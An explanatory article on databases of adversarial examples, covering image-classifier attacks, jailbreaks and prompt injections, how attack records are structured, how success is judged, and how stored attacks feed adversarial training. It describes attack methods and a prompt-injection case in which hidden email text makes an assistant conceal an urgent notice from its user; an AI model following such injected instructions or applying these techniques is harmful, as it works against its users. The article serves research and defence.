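# Databases of adversarial examples: how attacks on AI models are recorded, reused for training, shared and withheld

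## What is an adversarial example, and why keep a record of one?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen or altered to make an AI model give a wrong or forbidden output. It can be a photograph with faint noise added so that an image classifier labels it an ostrich, whatever it shows, or a malicious program modified just enough that a malware detector passes it as harmless. For chatbots, it is usually text. Companies, universities and government institutes that defend or study AI models store the inputs they find, with notes on how each one came about and which models it worked against. Such a collection is an attack catalogue, and each entry is a record. A record does not always include the working input, which is the exact image, text or file that triggers the failure.

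People were disguising spam to get past filters years before neural networks became common, but the term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues' *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter a neural network's answer, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried. Random noise was much less effective. When the researchers added so much of it to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, the classifier still got 51% right. Far fainter changes, computed to mislead it, reduced its accuracy to zero.

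### The definition for a classifier

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definition. An altered input x′ is an adversarial example if the model misclassifies it and it lies within a small distance ε (epsilon) of a natural input x, under a chosen distance measure. ε is the attacker's budget. The definition assumes that a change this small leaves the true label as it was, as when a 3 with a few specks added is still a 3. If the attacker had redrawn the 3 as a 7, a model that answered "7" would be right, and there would be no error to record. Many researchers also require that the model classified the original x correctly.

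Some attackers will accept any wrong answer, while others want a particular one. Someone hiding malware, for example, benefits only when a detector mistakes it for a harmless program.

### A worked example

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed that a change too small to notice can affect a model's output because the model adds up a great many small terms. The simplest case can be worked out on paper.

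Suppose a linear classifier distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so the input is 784 numbers, each between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies each pixel by its own fixed weight and adds up the products. It labels the image a 3 if the total is above zero and a 7 if it is below. Suppose also that the weights, some positive and some negative, have an average magnitude of 0.1, and that one image of a 3 scores 0.5.

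An attacker who knows the weights may now change each pixel by at most 0.01, about two and a half steps on the 256-step grey scale of an ordinary digital image. The attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. (This calculation ignores the fact that a pixel already at 0 cannot get darker.) Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 on average, and none cancel out because they all push the score in the same direction. Across 784 pixels, the score falls by 0.784, from 0.5 to −0.284, and the classifier labels the image "7".

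In general, the shift is ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. A larger image therefore allows a larger shift, even though each pixel still changes by only ε. If a coin toss decided the direction of each pixel's change, most of the effects would cancel and the typical shift would be about 0.028, a twenty-eighth of the attacker's. This partly explains why the digits classifier withstood heavy noise but failed on faint, carefully chosen changes.

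The size of the attacker's change depends on the perturbation norm, which measures how far an altered input lies from the original. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three norms in common use. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, here 0.01. L2 is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, here 0.01 × √784 = 0.28. L0 is the number of altered pixels, here all 784. The table compares this attack with another that has nearly the same effect but changes only eight pixels of average weight, flipping each from one end of the scale to the other.

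| Attack | Shift in score | Largest change (L∞) | Euclidean length (L2) | Pixels altered (L0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel moved by 0.01 | 0.784 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 784 |
| Eight pixels moved by 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 2.83 | 8 |

Flipping eight pixels is a hundred times larger than the other attack when measured by the largest change to any pixel, but about a hundred times smaller when measured by the number of pixels changed. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) surveys the extreme case, attacks that alter a single pixel. A record that gives a perturbation of 0.01 therefore means little unless it names the norm, the measure used for the size of the change. Carlini and Wagner decline to say which norm is best, since none matches human perception perfectly.

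### From one sum to a neural network

A neural network has no single list of weights that an attacker can read off in this way. For any particular image, though, a computer can work out the gradient: how much the network's error would rise if each pixel grew slightly brighter. Developers already compute gradients when they train a network, so the calculation is cheap. Goodfellow and colleagues let the gradient stand in for the weights and then do exactly what the attacker did above, moving every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the error. As a formula,

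x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where J is the error, θ the network's parameters, y the correct label, and "sign" keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient and discards its size. This is the fast gradient sign method. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues drove a simple linear classifier to 99.9% error and a neural network to 89.4%, with the network on average 97.6% confident in its wrong answers. A change of 0.25 is visible, although people still read the digits. Photographs, with many more pixels, need much less: in the best-known example, which Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, reproduce, a change with ε = 0.007 turns a correct "panda" into a confident "gibbon".

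Iterated attacks take many small gradient-sign steps instead of one large one. They recompute the gradient at each step and pull the image back if it has moved more than ε from the original. This procedure is called projected gradient descent, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argue in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that it is about the strongest attack that uses only gradients.

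The gradient-sign method has held up better than the linear explanation behind it. If that explanation were right, the network should behave like a linear classifier in the region around an image, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the network passes through many separate linear pieces between an image and its gradient-sign counterpart. Research into why the weakness exists continues, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) treats it as a property of most convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition. For anyone keeping a catalogue, how easily altered images can be made matters more than why they work. Anyone who has the model can make another with one gradient calculation, so a single stored image is seldom valuable in itself.

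### What the attacker knows

The attacker in the worked example knew every weight. An attack made with access to the model's parameters is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see the output, which may be a score for every possible answer or just the answer. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) adds a grey-box category for attackers with partial knowledge, such as where the training data came from.

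Keeping a model's parameters secret protects it less than one might expect, because an adversarial example made against one model often works on another. This property is called transferability. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow showed how to use it in an attack. They sent 800 queries to an image classifier hosted by Amazon, trained a simple substitute model on the answers, and made adversarial examples against the substitute, whose parameters they knew. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of these examples. The same procedure produced an error rate of 88.94% against a Google classifier.

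Transfer can also be weak, and it can be stronger in one direction than the other. In the original experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, examples made for one small digit-reading network caused an error rate of 20.3% on a still smaller network of the same design, while examples made for the smaller network caused an error rate of only 6.6% on the larger. Transferability largely determines whether a record of an attack on one company's model is useful to another company, or to an attacker who obtains the record.

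An attack also depends on what the attacker knows about the defence. A static attack set is a fixed collection of attacks, chosen before the defence under test existed or without regard to it. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker adjusts to the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) requires the attacker to build it after the defence is fully specified and with knowledge of how the defence works. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), a test of AI agents that browse the web, the non-adaptive attacker uses a fixed default pop-up for each test case, whatever the defence, while the adaptive attacker gets up to ten rounds to try a page, read the agent's response and revise.

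Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than static ones. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) bypassed thirteen published defences for image classifiers, whose inventors had all tried to test them adaptively. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) did the same with twelve defences for language models. The attack success rate (the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which an attack achieves its goal) was originally reported as close to zero for most of these defences, and adaptive attacks raised it above 90% for most of them. This matters for catalogues because an attack becomes static once someone writes it down.

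### When there is no distance to measure

Language models fit the definition badly. Researchers divide attacks on them into two main classes, according to who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, the user writes a prompt that gets the model to do something it was trained for safety reasons to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone else targets the user by hiding instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, to take over its task. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an assistant is sorting a user's mail. Hidden instructions in a marketing message cause the assistant to mark an urgent deadline notice as read and leave it out of its summary. In the public competition behind the paper, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (about 3%) succeeded.

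Neither class has a natural ε. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why. With images, staying close to the original was a stand-in for leaving the true label unchanged, and the label depended on the image. A jailbreak has no original to stay close to. If a model should never give instructions for making a weapon, it should not give them in response to any prompt, so the attacker is free to use role-play, very long inputs or gibberish. There were already signs of this with malware. Carlini and colleagues point out that the altered program has to keep doing its damage, but its distance from the original doesn't matter.

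Success is also harder to define. An image classifier's error can be checked against a label, but "harmful" has no formal definition, and researchers commonly ask another language model to judge. Some attacks succeed technically but give the user nothing new, as when a user supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it. Prompt injections are easier to score, because researchers can check whether the assistant took the action the attacker wanted, such as sending an email, but the range of possible attacks is just as open. Rando and colleagues accept that researchers could invent bounded versions of the problem, for instance by limiting jailbreaks to a prefix of fixed length, but observe that the field has mostly preferred to work on the unbounded one. As a result, nobody can say a chatbot is safe "up to ε", and there is no agreed measure of how far the attacker had to go in a recorded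 jailbreak.

Prompt injections against web agents also transfer between models, though unevenly. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for injections that worked on DeepSeek-R1, a less robust model. Records of attacks that defeat a well-defended model are the most valuable because those attacks tend to defeat weaker models too.

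### Reasons for keeping records, and four kinds of catalogue

The oldest reason to keep adversarial examples is to train models on them. In an early form of adversarial training, Szegedy and colleagues kept a pool of adversarial examples, constantly replaced part of it with new ones, and mixed it into the ordinary training images. A second use is regression testing, the software engineering practice of rerunning old failures after every change to a system in case one has come back. Old attacks can serve as test material for a long time. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bug bounty programme (which pays outsiders to report flaws), the British and American government AI institutes, and published papers. Each is a template that a tester can apply to a new question without writing a new attack.

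Defenders can also use records to detect attacks, by comparing incoming inputs with stored ones or training a filter on them. Records may also help investigators work out who is behind an attack. Several incidents that share an odd encoding could point to one tool or one group, though a prompt that anybody could have copied from a public forum doesn't help identify the attacker. Because attacks transfer between models, sharing a record can also warn others. After their competition, Dziemian and colleagues gave each partner laboratory the successful attacks on its own models.

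These uses call for different records, and there are four kinds of catalogue. Archives of samples hold the altered inputs. Most are by-products of research on images. One, listed in the review of one-pixel attacks, contains 2,500 pictures with between 1 and 15 pixels changed in each. Repositories of attack prompts do the same for text, and their quality varies widely. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) compares several, ranging from 448 handwritten prompts with no accompanying information to a corpus of 262,000 without attack categories. It adds 114,000 more, generated by applying 912 strategies to 125 starting requests.

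A vulnerability database lists flaws in products, but doesn't have to include an input that triggers them. The format comes from software security, where the CVE list gives each publicly known flaw an identifier. It suits AI models only loosely, because a jailbreak can seldom be traced to a faulty line of code. Developers also often update their models without announcing it, so an entry that names an affected version may be hard to check.

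Knowledge bases of techniques are even more abstract. They describe and classify methods of attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), from the American standards agency NIST, groups attacks by the stage of a system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) divides attacks much more finely, with 507 categories at the lowest level, and contains 6,366 attack records taken from published papers. Queen Mary University of London's *Visual adversarial attacks and defenses* is a public table of methods for images and video, and researchers can submit their own.

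In every kind of catalogue, the details that make a record useful to a defender also make it useful to an attacker. A defender needs an attack's exact wording, and the name of the model it worked on, to retrain the model or test a fix, and an attacker needs the same details to repeat the attack. Researchers have handled this problem differently. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) presents a program that evolves jailbreaks automatically. It withholds the full database of successful templates as too dangerous but releases the program's source code, so the restriction deters casual attackers more than determined ones. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) argues for giving researchers the attacks on request, because nobody can test a defence against adaptive attacks without having some. It also reports that only 7% of the attacks that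 beat a defended Qwen model worked when replayed once on a Llama model behind the same defence. Such low transfer makes the collection safer to share, but less useful to anyone defending a model other than Qwen.

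## What does a record of an attack contain?

A record of an attack on an image classifier usually consists of two images, a label, and notes on how one image was turned into the other. There is no standard format. Researchers built most public archives to answer one question each, and kept the fields that question needed. A complete record would give the original input, the altered input, the true label, the perturbation norm and budget, the attack method and its settings, the model the attacker worked against (the source model), any other models the altered input fools, the number of queries, and when and how the attack was found.

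### The two images and the label

Armory's *Adversarial Datasets* documents the ready-made test sets that come with Armory, a toolkit for testing models against attacks. Most of them include the clean image, the attacked image and the true label for each example. If a model classifies the clean image correctly and the attacked one incorrectly, the attack caused the error. Without the clean image, a defender couldn't tell whether the model would have made the mistake anyway. The defender can also subtract the clean image from the attacked one to recover the perturbation, and use the label as the correct answer when retraining the model. The sets are small. One has 1,000 photographs altered to fool ResNet-50, a common image network, and another has five satellite images per class.

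One set, APRICOT, consists of photographs of real scenes that contain a physical patch, a printed pattern meant to make an object detector see something that isn't there. It has 138 images for development and 873 for testing, with no matching photographs without the patch. Perturbation norms are of little use here because a patch can change the pixels it covers by any amount, so the more useful measure is how much of the image it covers. For scenes from the driving simulator CARLA, Armory defines a small patch as one that fills up to 0.5% of the image and a large patch as one that fills between 0.75% and 1%. The CARLA images have a green screen in place of a finished patch. The tester generates a patch to put there, so the attack can be adapted to the defence under test.

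### How far the image moved

The norm and budget record how much an attacker was allowed to change an input, but not whether the attack found the smallest change that would work. An attack that needed a change of 0.05 to fool a model may have missed a much smaller one. *UG100 Dataset* (Marro and Lombardi, 2022) presents an archive that can settle this for small networks. Marro and Lombardi ran seven approximate attacks, one of them plain random noise, and an exact solver called MIPVerify. The solver searches for the nearest image that changes the network's answer, while raising a lower bound, a distance within which it has proved that no such image exists. When the distance to the nearest image found equals the lower bound, that distance is the true minimum.

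The archive covers 2,241 handwritten digits and 2,269 small photographs, with nine networks for each collection. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) reports that the best of the seven attacks overshot the minimum distance by an average of 4.09% for digits and 2.21% for photographs. Faster settings, which took about eight hours on a desktop computer, did about as well. A defender can therefore use the distance in an ordinary record as a good estimate of the minimum for networks like these. Anyone with a new attack can compare its results with the proven distances.

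It is unknown whether this holds for large models, because they are too big for the solver. The largest network in the archive has about 80,000 parameters, yet the full run took some 45,000 processor-core hours on a computing cluster. The solver still failed to determine the minimum for about 12% of the digits and 16% of the photographs.

The file format also matters, because saving an image in an ordinary 8-bit file rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 1/255. An image that only just fools a network may stop working after this rounding. For 98% of the photographs, the best attack came within 1/255 of the minimum. A good record includes either the unrounded values or confirmation that the attack still works after rounding.

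Norms also don't match what people see well. Rotating a picture slightly is almost invisible but produces a large distance, because nearly every pixel changes (*Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, 2022). Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues built a database to test how well norms match perception in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019). They attacked 12 photographs with six methods at five strengths each, producing 360 images, and showed each one beside its original to 18 volunteers. The volunteers rated the damage on a five-point scale from "very annoying" to "imperceptible".

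Fezza and colleagues conclude that the norms do not correlate with human judgement. Norms ignore how the changed pixels relate to one another and treat every change as equally important. The best of fifteen other measures, Most Apparent Distortion, had a correlation of 0.977 with the average ratings, where 1 is perfect. That figure may be too high, because the researchers chose attack strengths whose effects ranged from invisible to ugly. Ranking images over such a wide range is easier than ranking faint changes, which are what most attackers want. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that a different measure, which compares two images by how a neural network represents them, also tracks visibility well. An archive needs to keep both the original and the altered image, not just the norm, for anyone to apply a better measure later.

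### Which attack, against which model

A defender can learn what to prepare for from the name of the attack method, but the name identifies the attack only loosely. *MAD* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) lists 30 attacks, with the norm each one uses and whether the attacker needs the model's parameters. It lists DeepFool with L2 and the Carlini-Wagner attack with L∞, while the dataset of the PRAT project, described below, lists DeepFool with L∞ and Carlini-Wagner with L2. Both methods exist in several versions, so a record needs the norm as well as the name. It also needs the settings, because the same method can be run differently. For example, projected gradient descent takes 5,000 steps in one version of UG100 and 200 in another.

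What a defender can learn from a stored image depends on the model it was made to fool. Peng and colleagues made all their images against a single ResNet-18 network and kept only those that fooled it. Testing a different network on these images measures how well they transfer, but gives little evidence of how that network would fare against a fresh attack. Because the team discarded the failures, the archive also can't be used to work out how often each attack failed. The team dropped some methods entirely because they produced too few usable images, which left 22 attacks on digits and 29 on photographs.

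If a record includes the attack's date, a defender can test a model only on attacks newer than those it was trained on, which is closer to what a deployed model will face. Peng and colleagues took each attack's year into account when they divided the attacks between training and testing. The number of queries an attack needs helps a company choose a defence. Limiting how many queries each account may send, or looking for accounts that send unusually many, can help against a black-box attack that needs thousands of queries but not against one that needs five.

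### Working out the method from the image

When a company finds an adversarial image in its incoming traffic, it does not know which attack produced the image, so the method field in its record is empty. Ambati, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *PRAT*, asked whether a defender could identify the attack from the image alone. They generated more than 180,000 images with 13 attacks against three networks, and varied the size of the perturbation so that a classifier could not rely on size to identify the attack.

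Ambati and colleagues' system works in two stages. One network reconstructs an estimate of the clean image, which is subtracted from the attacked image to estimate the perturbation, which they call a signature. A second network then uses the signature and the attacked image together to identify the attack. Training the first network required the clean originals, which is another reason to store them.

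The system named the right attack 80.14% of the time, against about 8% for random guessing. An ordinary image network trained on the same data reached 73.20%, so most of the ability comes from having a large labelled archive. Stronger attacks left clearer traces, and accuracy on the fast gradient sign method rose from 74.9% at a budget of 2 grey levels out of 255 to 94.5% at 16. The system most often confused three methods that aim for the smallest possible change. Accuracy fell only slightly, to between 67% and 74%, when Ambati and colleagues trained the system on images made against one network and tested it on images made against another, so the traces come largely from the attack method.

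They also grouped the attacks into three families: those that use gradients, those that use only the model's decisions, and those that apply one perturbation to many images. The system identified the family 84.72% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time for attacks absent from its training data. That is a serious weakness, because investigators most need help with new attacks. The family labels also need checking, because the paper's text puts random noise and blurring in the decision-based family, while its summary table marks them as gradient-based.

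Correctly identifying the technique usually doesn't identify the attacker, because anyone can download the software for most of these techniques. It can still narrow an investigation. Traces of a gradient attack in an image suggest that the attacker had the model's parameters or a good substitute, so a company might look for a leak.

### What changes when the input is text

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark and archive, provides a widely used format for recording jailbreaks. Each record contains the forbidden request and its category, the full attack prompt, the model's response, and a yes-or-no verdict on whether the jailbreak worked. It also gives the number of queries and the length of the prompts and responses. Alongside the records, the archive stores details that apply to a whole batch, such as the attack's settings and its overall success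 rate.

Researchers record how often an attack works and how many attempts it takes, instead of a perturbation norm. A norm measures the distance between an original image and its altered version, so anyone with both images can recompute it. A success rate has to be calculated from a batch of attempts, because a single record shows only whether one attempt worked.

The query count can be misleading if it leaves out queries used to prepare the attack. Against Vicuna, an open chatbot, an attack that uses a second language model to rewrite the prompt averaged 34 queries, while a gradient-based search for a suffix took 256,000. A third attack averaged two, but it started from a template that its inventors had already optimised, and Chao and colleagues did not count the queries used to optimise it.

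A yes-or-no field is also a poor way to record transferability, because an attack's success rate can vary widely between target models. The suffixes found on Vicuna worked for 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 but 4% of requests to GPT-4. A usable entry names the source and target models, with their versions, and gives a separate result for each pair.

### How reliable is the verdict?

Whether an attack counts as successful depends heavily on how the responses are judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues ran eight attacks on three open models and scored the responses in several ways. The simplest judge searches for phrases such as apologies and refusals, and counts an attack as successful if it finds none. By that standard, translating requests into languages with little training data worked 96.0% of the time, the highest rate of the eight attacks. When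 a language model judged whether the responses were specific and convincing, the rate was 2.7%, the lowest of the eight. In 31 of the 50 Vicuna responses the researchers examined, the model had only translated the request back into English.

A stricter judge can give a higher success rate. An attack that wraps the request in layers of science fiction never succeeded according to a classifier trained on human preferences, but it succeeded 37.3% of the time according to the language model. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for these responses, so their results don't show which judge is right.

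Two studies that compared judges with human labels reached very different conclusions. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority view of three experts on 300 examples. Agreement ranged from 56.0% for phrase matching to 90.7% for a large language model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports on 6,642 responses that an automated judge had marked as successful attacks. Human labellers rated only 1,437 of them, about 22%, as harmful. Four other automated judges, tested on responses from this collection, did only slightly better on average than a coin toss.

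Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of examples. One judge had already marked every response in the larger study as a successful attack, so the study lacked easy cases such as flat refusals. Its results are a poor guide to how judges perform on everyday traffic but a good guide to what ends up in a catalogue, because catalogues mostly keep attacks that some judge has approved. Attacks that try thousands of variations add to the errors, because with enough attempts one harmless response will probably fool the judge and be stored as a success.

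A judge's error rates can also differ from one model to another. Suppose two chatbots each give in to half of the test requests. On the first chatbot's responses, the judge catches 90% of the real successes and wrongly flags 30% of the failures, so the measured success rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 60%. On the second chatbot's responses, it catches 76% of the successes and wrongly flags 16% of the failures, which gives 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time for both chatbots, and they are equally safe, but the first looks much worse. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use a case like this in *Comparison requires valid measurement* to argue that researchers should report a judge's errors separately for each model and each attack. The safest policy for a catalogue is to store the response as well as the verdict, so that a better judge can score it again.

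### Settings that decide the result

Success rates also depend on how many attempts the tester allowed. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed later. If a prompt has a 1% chance of working each time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − 0.99ᴷ, or about 98% for 392 attempts.

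Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for a rival. Chouldechova and colleagues noticed that Huang's method was counted as successful if the best of 392 responses to a request passed, while the rival got only one response per request. In their own test, they sent 160 supposedly harmful requests, unchanged, to a Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature and got a success rate of 83%. Not all of those requests were actually harmful. Of ten in a category on political activities, they found that only one clearly broke the rules it was supposed to test.

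Nguyen and colleagues saw something similar at an ordinary temperature. A Llama 2 model refused all 50 unmodified requests when they tried each request once. When they tried each one 100 times, the language-model judge found at least one successful response for half of them, though some of the outputs were incoherent. In another test, an attack that rewrites the request led the science-fiction attack by 32 percentage points. The rewriting attack fell 50 points behind when the researchers limited each attack to five responses, but they also cut the number of separate searches it ran.

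An attack's result is very hard to reproduce if the record leaves out the temperature, the number of attempts or the rule for choosing among responses. Chao and colleagues avoid part of the problem by fixing the temperature at zero, which removes most of the randomness, and by limiting responses to 150 tokens (words or pieces of words) by default. These settings make results easier to compare, but tests that use them can miss failures that appear only when the model answers many times. Missing details are common, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they release. It is usually impossible to recover the missing details later unless the original team kept detailed logs.

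### Two records side by side

The table shows two invented records, with the working inputs left out.

| Field | Image record | Text record |
|---|---|---|
| Original input | Photograph of a stop sign, 224 × 224 pixels | Request for a phishing email |
| Working input | Left out (unrounded pixel values) | Left out (a role-play prompt of 410 tokens) |
| Correct output | "Stop sign" | Refusal |
| Actual output | "Speed limit" | A complete phishing email, stored in full |
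| Size of change | L∞, budget 8/255, used 6/255 | Not applicable |
| Attack and settings | Projected gradient descent, 200 steps, random seed stored | Rewriting by a second language model, 8 searches of 3 rounds each |
| Attacker's access | White-box | Black-box |
| Source model | ResNet-50, exact parameter file identified | Hosted chatbot A, version of 3 March 2026, temperature 0.8 |
| Other models | Fools DenseNet-121, does not fool Inception v3 | Chatbot B: 2 of 10 attempts; chatbot C: 0 of 10 |
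| Queries | None to a live system | 24, first success on the 9th |
| Verdict | Output differs from the true label | Success according to a named model judge; one human reviewer agreed |
| Repeat test | Same result after rounding to 8 bits | 6 of 10 attempts |
| How and when found | Internal test, 12 May 2026 | Report from an outside tester, 3 March 2026 |

Leaving out the working input protects the image record less than the text record. Anyone with the original photograph, the parameter file and the settings could rebuild the altered image in moments. Somebody who repeated the text attack would probably get a different prompt, or perhaps none that worked if the company had updated the chatbot since March.

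## How does a stored attack become training data with the right answer?

To train a model on a stored attack, a developer pairs the attack input with the output the model should have given. For an altered photograph, that output is usually the original photograph's label, which the record already contains, but for a jailbreak or a prompt injection, somebody has to write the correct response.

### The training objective

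Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to lower its average error over many examples. Adversarial training lowers the average error on the worst version of each example that an attacker could make. Mądry and colleagues express this as

min over θ of E [ max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(h(x′), y) ],

where x is an original input, y its true label, h the model and θ the model's parameters. L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is, and E stands for the average over all inputs.

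The formula describes two alternating steps. In the inner search, the parameters stay fixed and an attack such as projected gradient descent looks for the x′ within ε of x with the largest loss. In the outer step, x′ stays fixed and training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on it, as if it were an ordinary image with the label y. The next search attacks the updated model. If the loss were small even for the worst x′, no attack within ε could succeed. In practice, the x′ that the search finds may not be the worst one, so a small loss on it doesn't guarantee that other attacks will fail.

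For the linear classifier of 3s and 7s, the attack that lowers the score by 0.784 is already the exact solution to the inner search. The outer step can counter it by raising the clean image's score. It can also shrink weights that do little to separate the two digits, which weakens the attack because its effect is proportional to the total size of the weights.

### Replacing the search with a lookup

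The inner search for attacks takes up most of the training time. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) timed it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Ordinary training took 55 minutes, while adversarial training took 2,027 minutes, including 1,813 for the attacks. Using one attack step per image instead of ten cut training to 435 minutes, but accuracy on attacked images fell from 47.07% to 22.3%.

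Looking up an attack in a catalogue takes almost no computation. When a model trains on stored attacks, the objective is the average of L(h(x′), y) over the stored pairs, with no maximum to compute. Each x′ was a bad case for the model the attacker targeted, and it stays the same while the model in training changes.

Training on a stored adversarial image can correct the model's answer to that image without making the model any harder to attack. Suppose training leaves the linear classifier's clean score at 0.5 and the weights at the same size, but reverses the sign of a quarter of them. The stored perturbation now raises the score at those 196 pixels, so its total effect is a drop of 0.392 instead of 0.784. The score ends at 0.108 and the classifier correctly answers "3". An attacker who computes a new perturbation for the new weights still gets the full drop of 0.784, and the classifier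 answers "7".

Stored attacks can still save work if they are recent. Zheng and colleagues kept each image's perturbation from one pass through the training data to the next, adding one attack step each time. This made training 12 to 14 times faster than the usual method, with similar robustness. It worked because a model changes little between neighbouring passes. But the model changes quickly at the start of training, so the earliest perturbations soon became useless, and the researchers had to periodically discard the whole store and start again. The pool that Szegedy and colleagues kept in 2013 also relied on constant replacement. A catalogue of attacks on other companies' models is less suitable because its attacks are older and come from models that may differ greatly from the one in training.

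### When the original label no longer fits

Keeping the original label is safe only if the change is too small to alter what a person sees. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), with changes held to the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel. They attacked 10,000 test images, and their best network misclassified 2,629. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled those images. By the researchers' criteria, 727 no longer matched their original labels. In 39% of these, most of the human labellers gave the same wrong answer as the network.

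Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would label about 90% of all the attacked images correctly. The study was small, and the attack did not cause every error. The volunteers' accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions, which implies that they also mislabeled more than a tenth of the clean versions. The images came from attacks on an unusually robust network, and earlier research found that such attacks are more likely to fool people. Labels therefore need the closest checking in records of attacks on robust models.

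Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* that inherited labels do damage even when an image is only slightly ambiguous. If one person in ten would call an attacked image of a horse a dog, the label "horse" overstates how clearly the image shows a horse. When every image in the collection is this ambiguous, the effect resembles getting 10% of the labels wrong. Their analysis also predicts more label noise when ε is larger or when the original images were already ambiguous.

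Dong and colleagues use this to explain why a model's accuracy on attacked test images often peaks partway through training and then declines. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 47.35% to 41.42%, a drop of 5.93 percentage points. They replaced each label with a mixture of the original label and the probabilities given by a model that had already been adversarially trained. The drop shrank to 0.25 points, and the peak rose to 49.05%.

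Softer labels can steady training for other reasons, so the improvement doesn't prove that wrong labels caused the decline. A second experiment is better evidence and closer to how a catalogue works. The researchers attacked a set of images once, stored the results, and trained a new model on them in the ordinary way. Accuracy again peaked and then declined when the perturbations were fairly large. It did not decline with much stronger random noise, which blurs an image without pushing it towards another class.

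Wrong labels can also teach a model to ignore changes that matter. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) describes "invariance-based" adversarial examples, in which the true label changes but the model's answer does not. For example, a 3 is redrawn as a 5, but the model still reads it as a 3.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, made such images from handwritten digits and showed them to 40 people. They counted an image as a success if at least 70% of the viewers agreed on a new label. A program succeeded on 21% of images when it could change each pixel by up to 0.3, and on 37% when the limit was 0.4. A researcher who edited the digits by hand succeeded on 88% with the 0.4 limit.

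They then tested a model that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of test images if no pixel changed by more than 0.4. The model agreed with people on 63% of the images the program made within that limit, and on 12% of the hand-made ones. The proof is valid, but it guarantees the old label for images that people now read differently. Models trained to resist larger changes did worse on this test, and even those trained to resist small changes did worse than an undefended network. Adding slightly rotated and shifted digits to the training data helped but did not solve the problem.

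A smaller ε only partly solves the problem, because a distance that leaves one image's meaning intact can change another's. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance measure that is always consistent with the true labels is as hard as solving the classification task. In practice, a catalogue can have people relabel a sample of the altered images, then drop or correct the ones whose meaning has changed.

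The fast gradient sign method uses a label to compute the noise it adds to an image, and a model can learn to infer that label from the noise. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) calls this label leaking and reports that it made some models more accurate on attacked photographs than on clean ones. Its remedy is to compute the attack from the model's predicted label instead.

### Writing the answer for a language model

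The right response to a jailbreak is a refusal, or a safe reply that helps with any legitimate part of the request. Training on bad responses can also do harm. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) found that an existing training collection contained responses that began by refusing and then complied. A model cannot learn a consistent rule from such responses.

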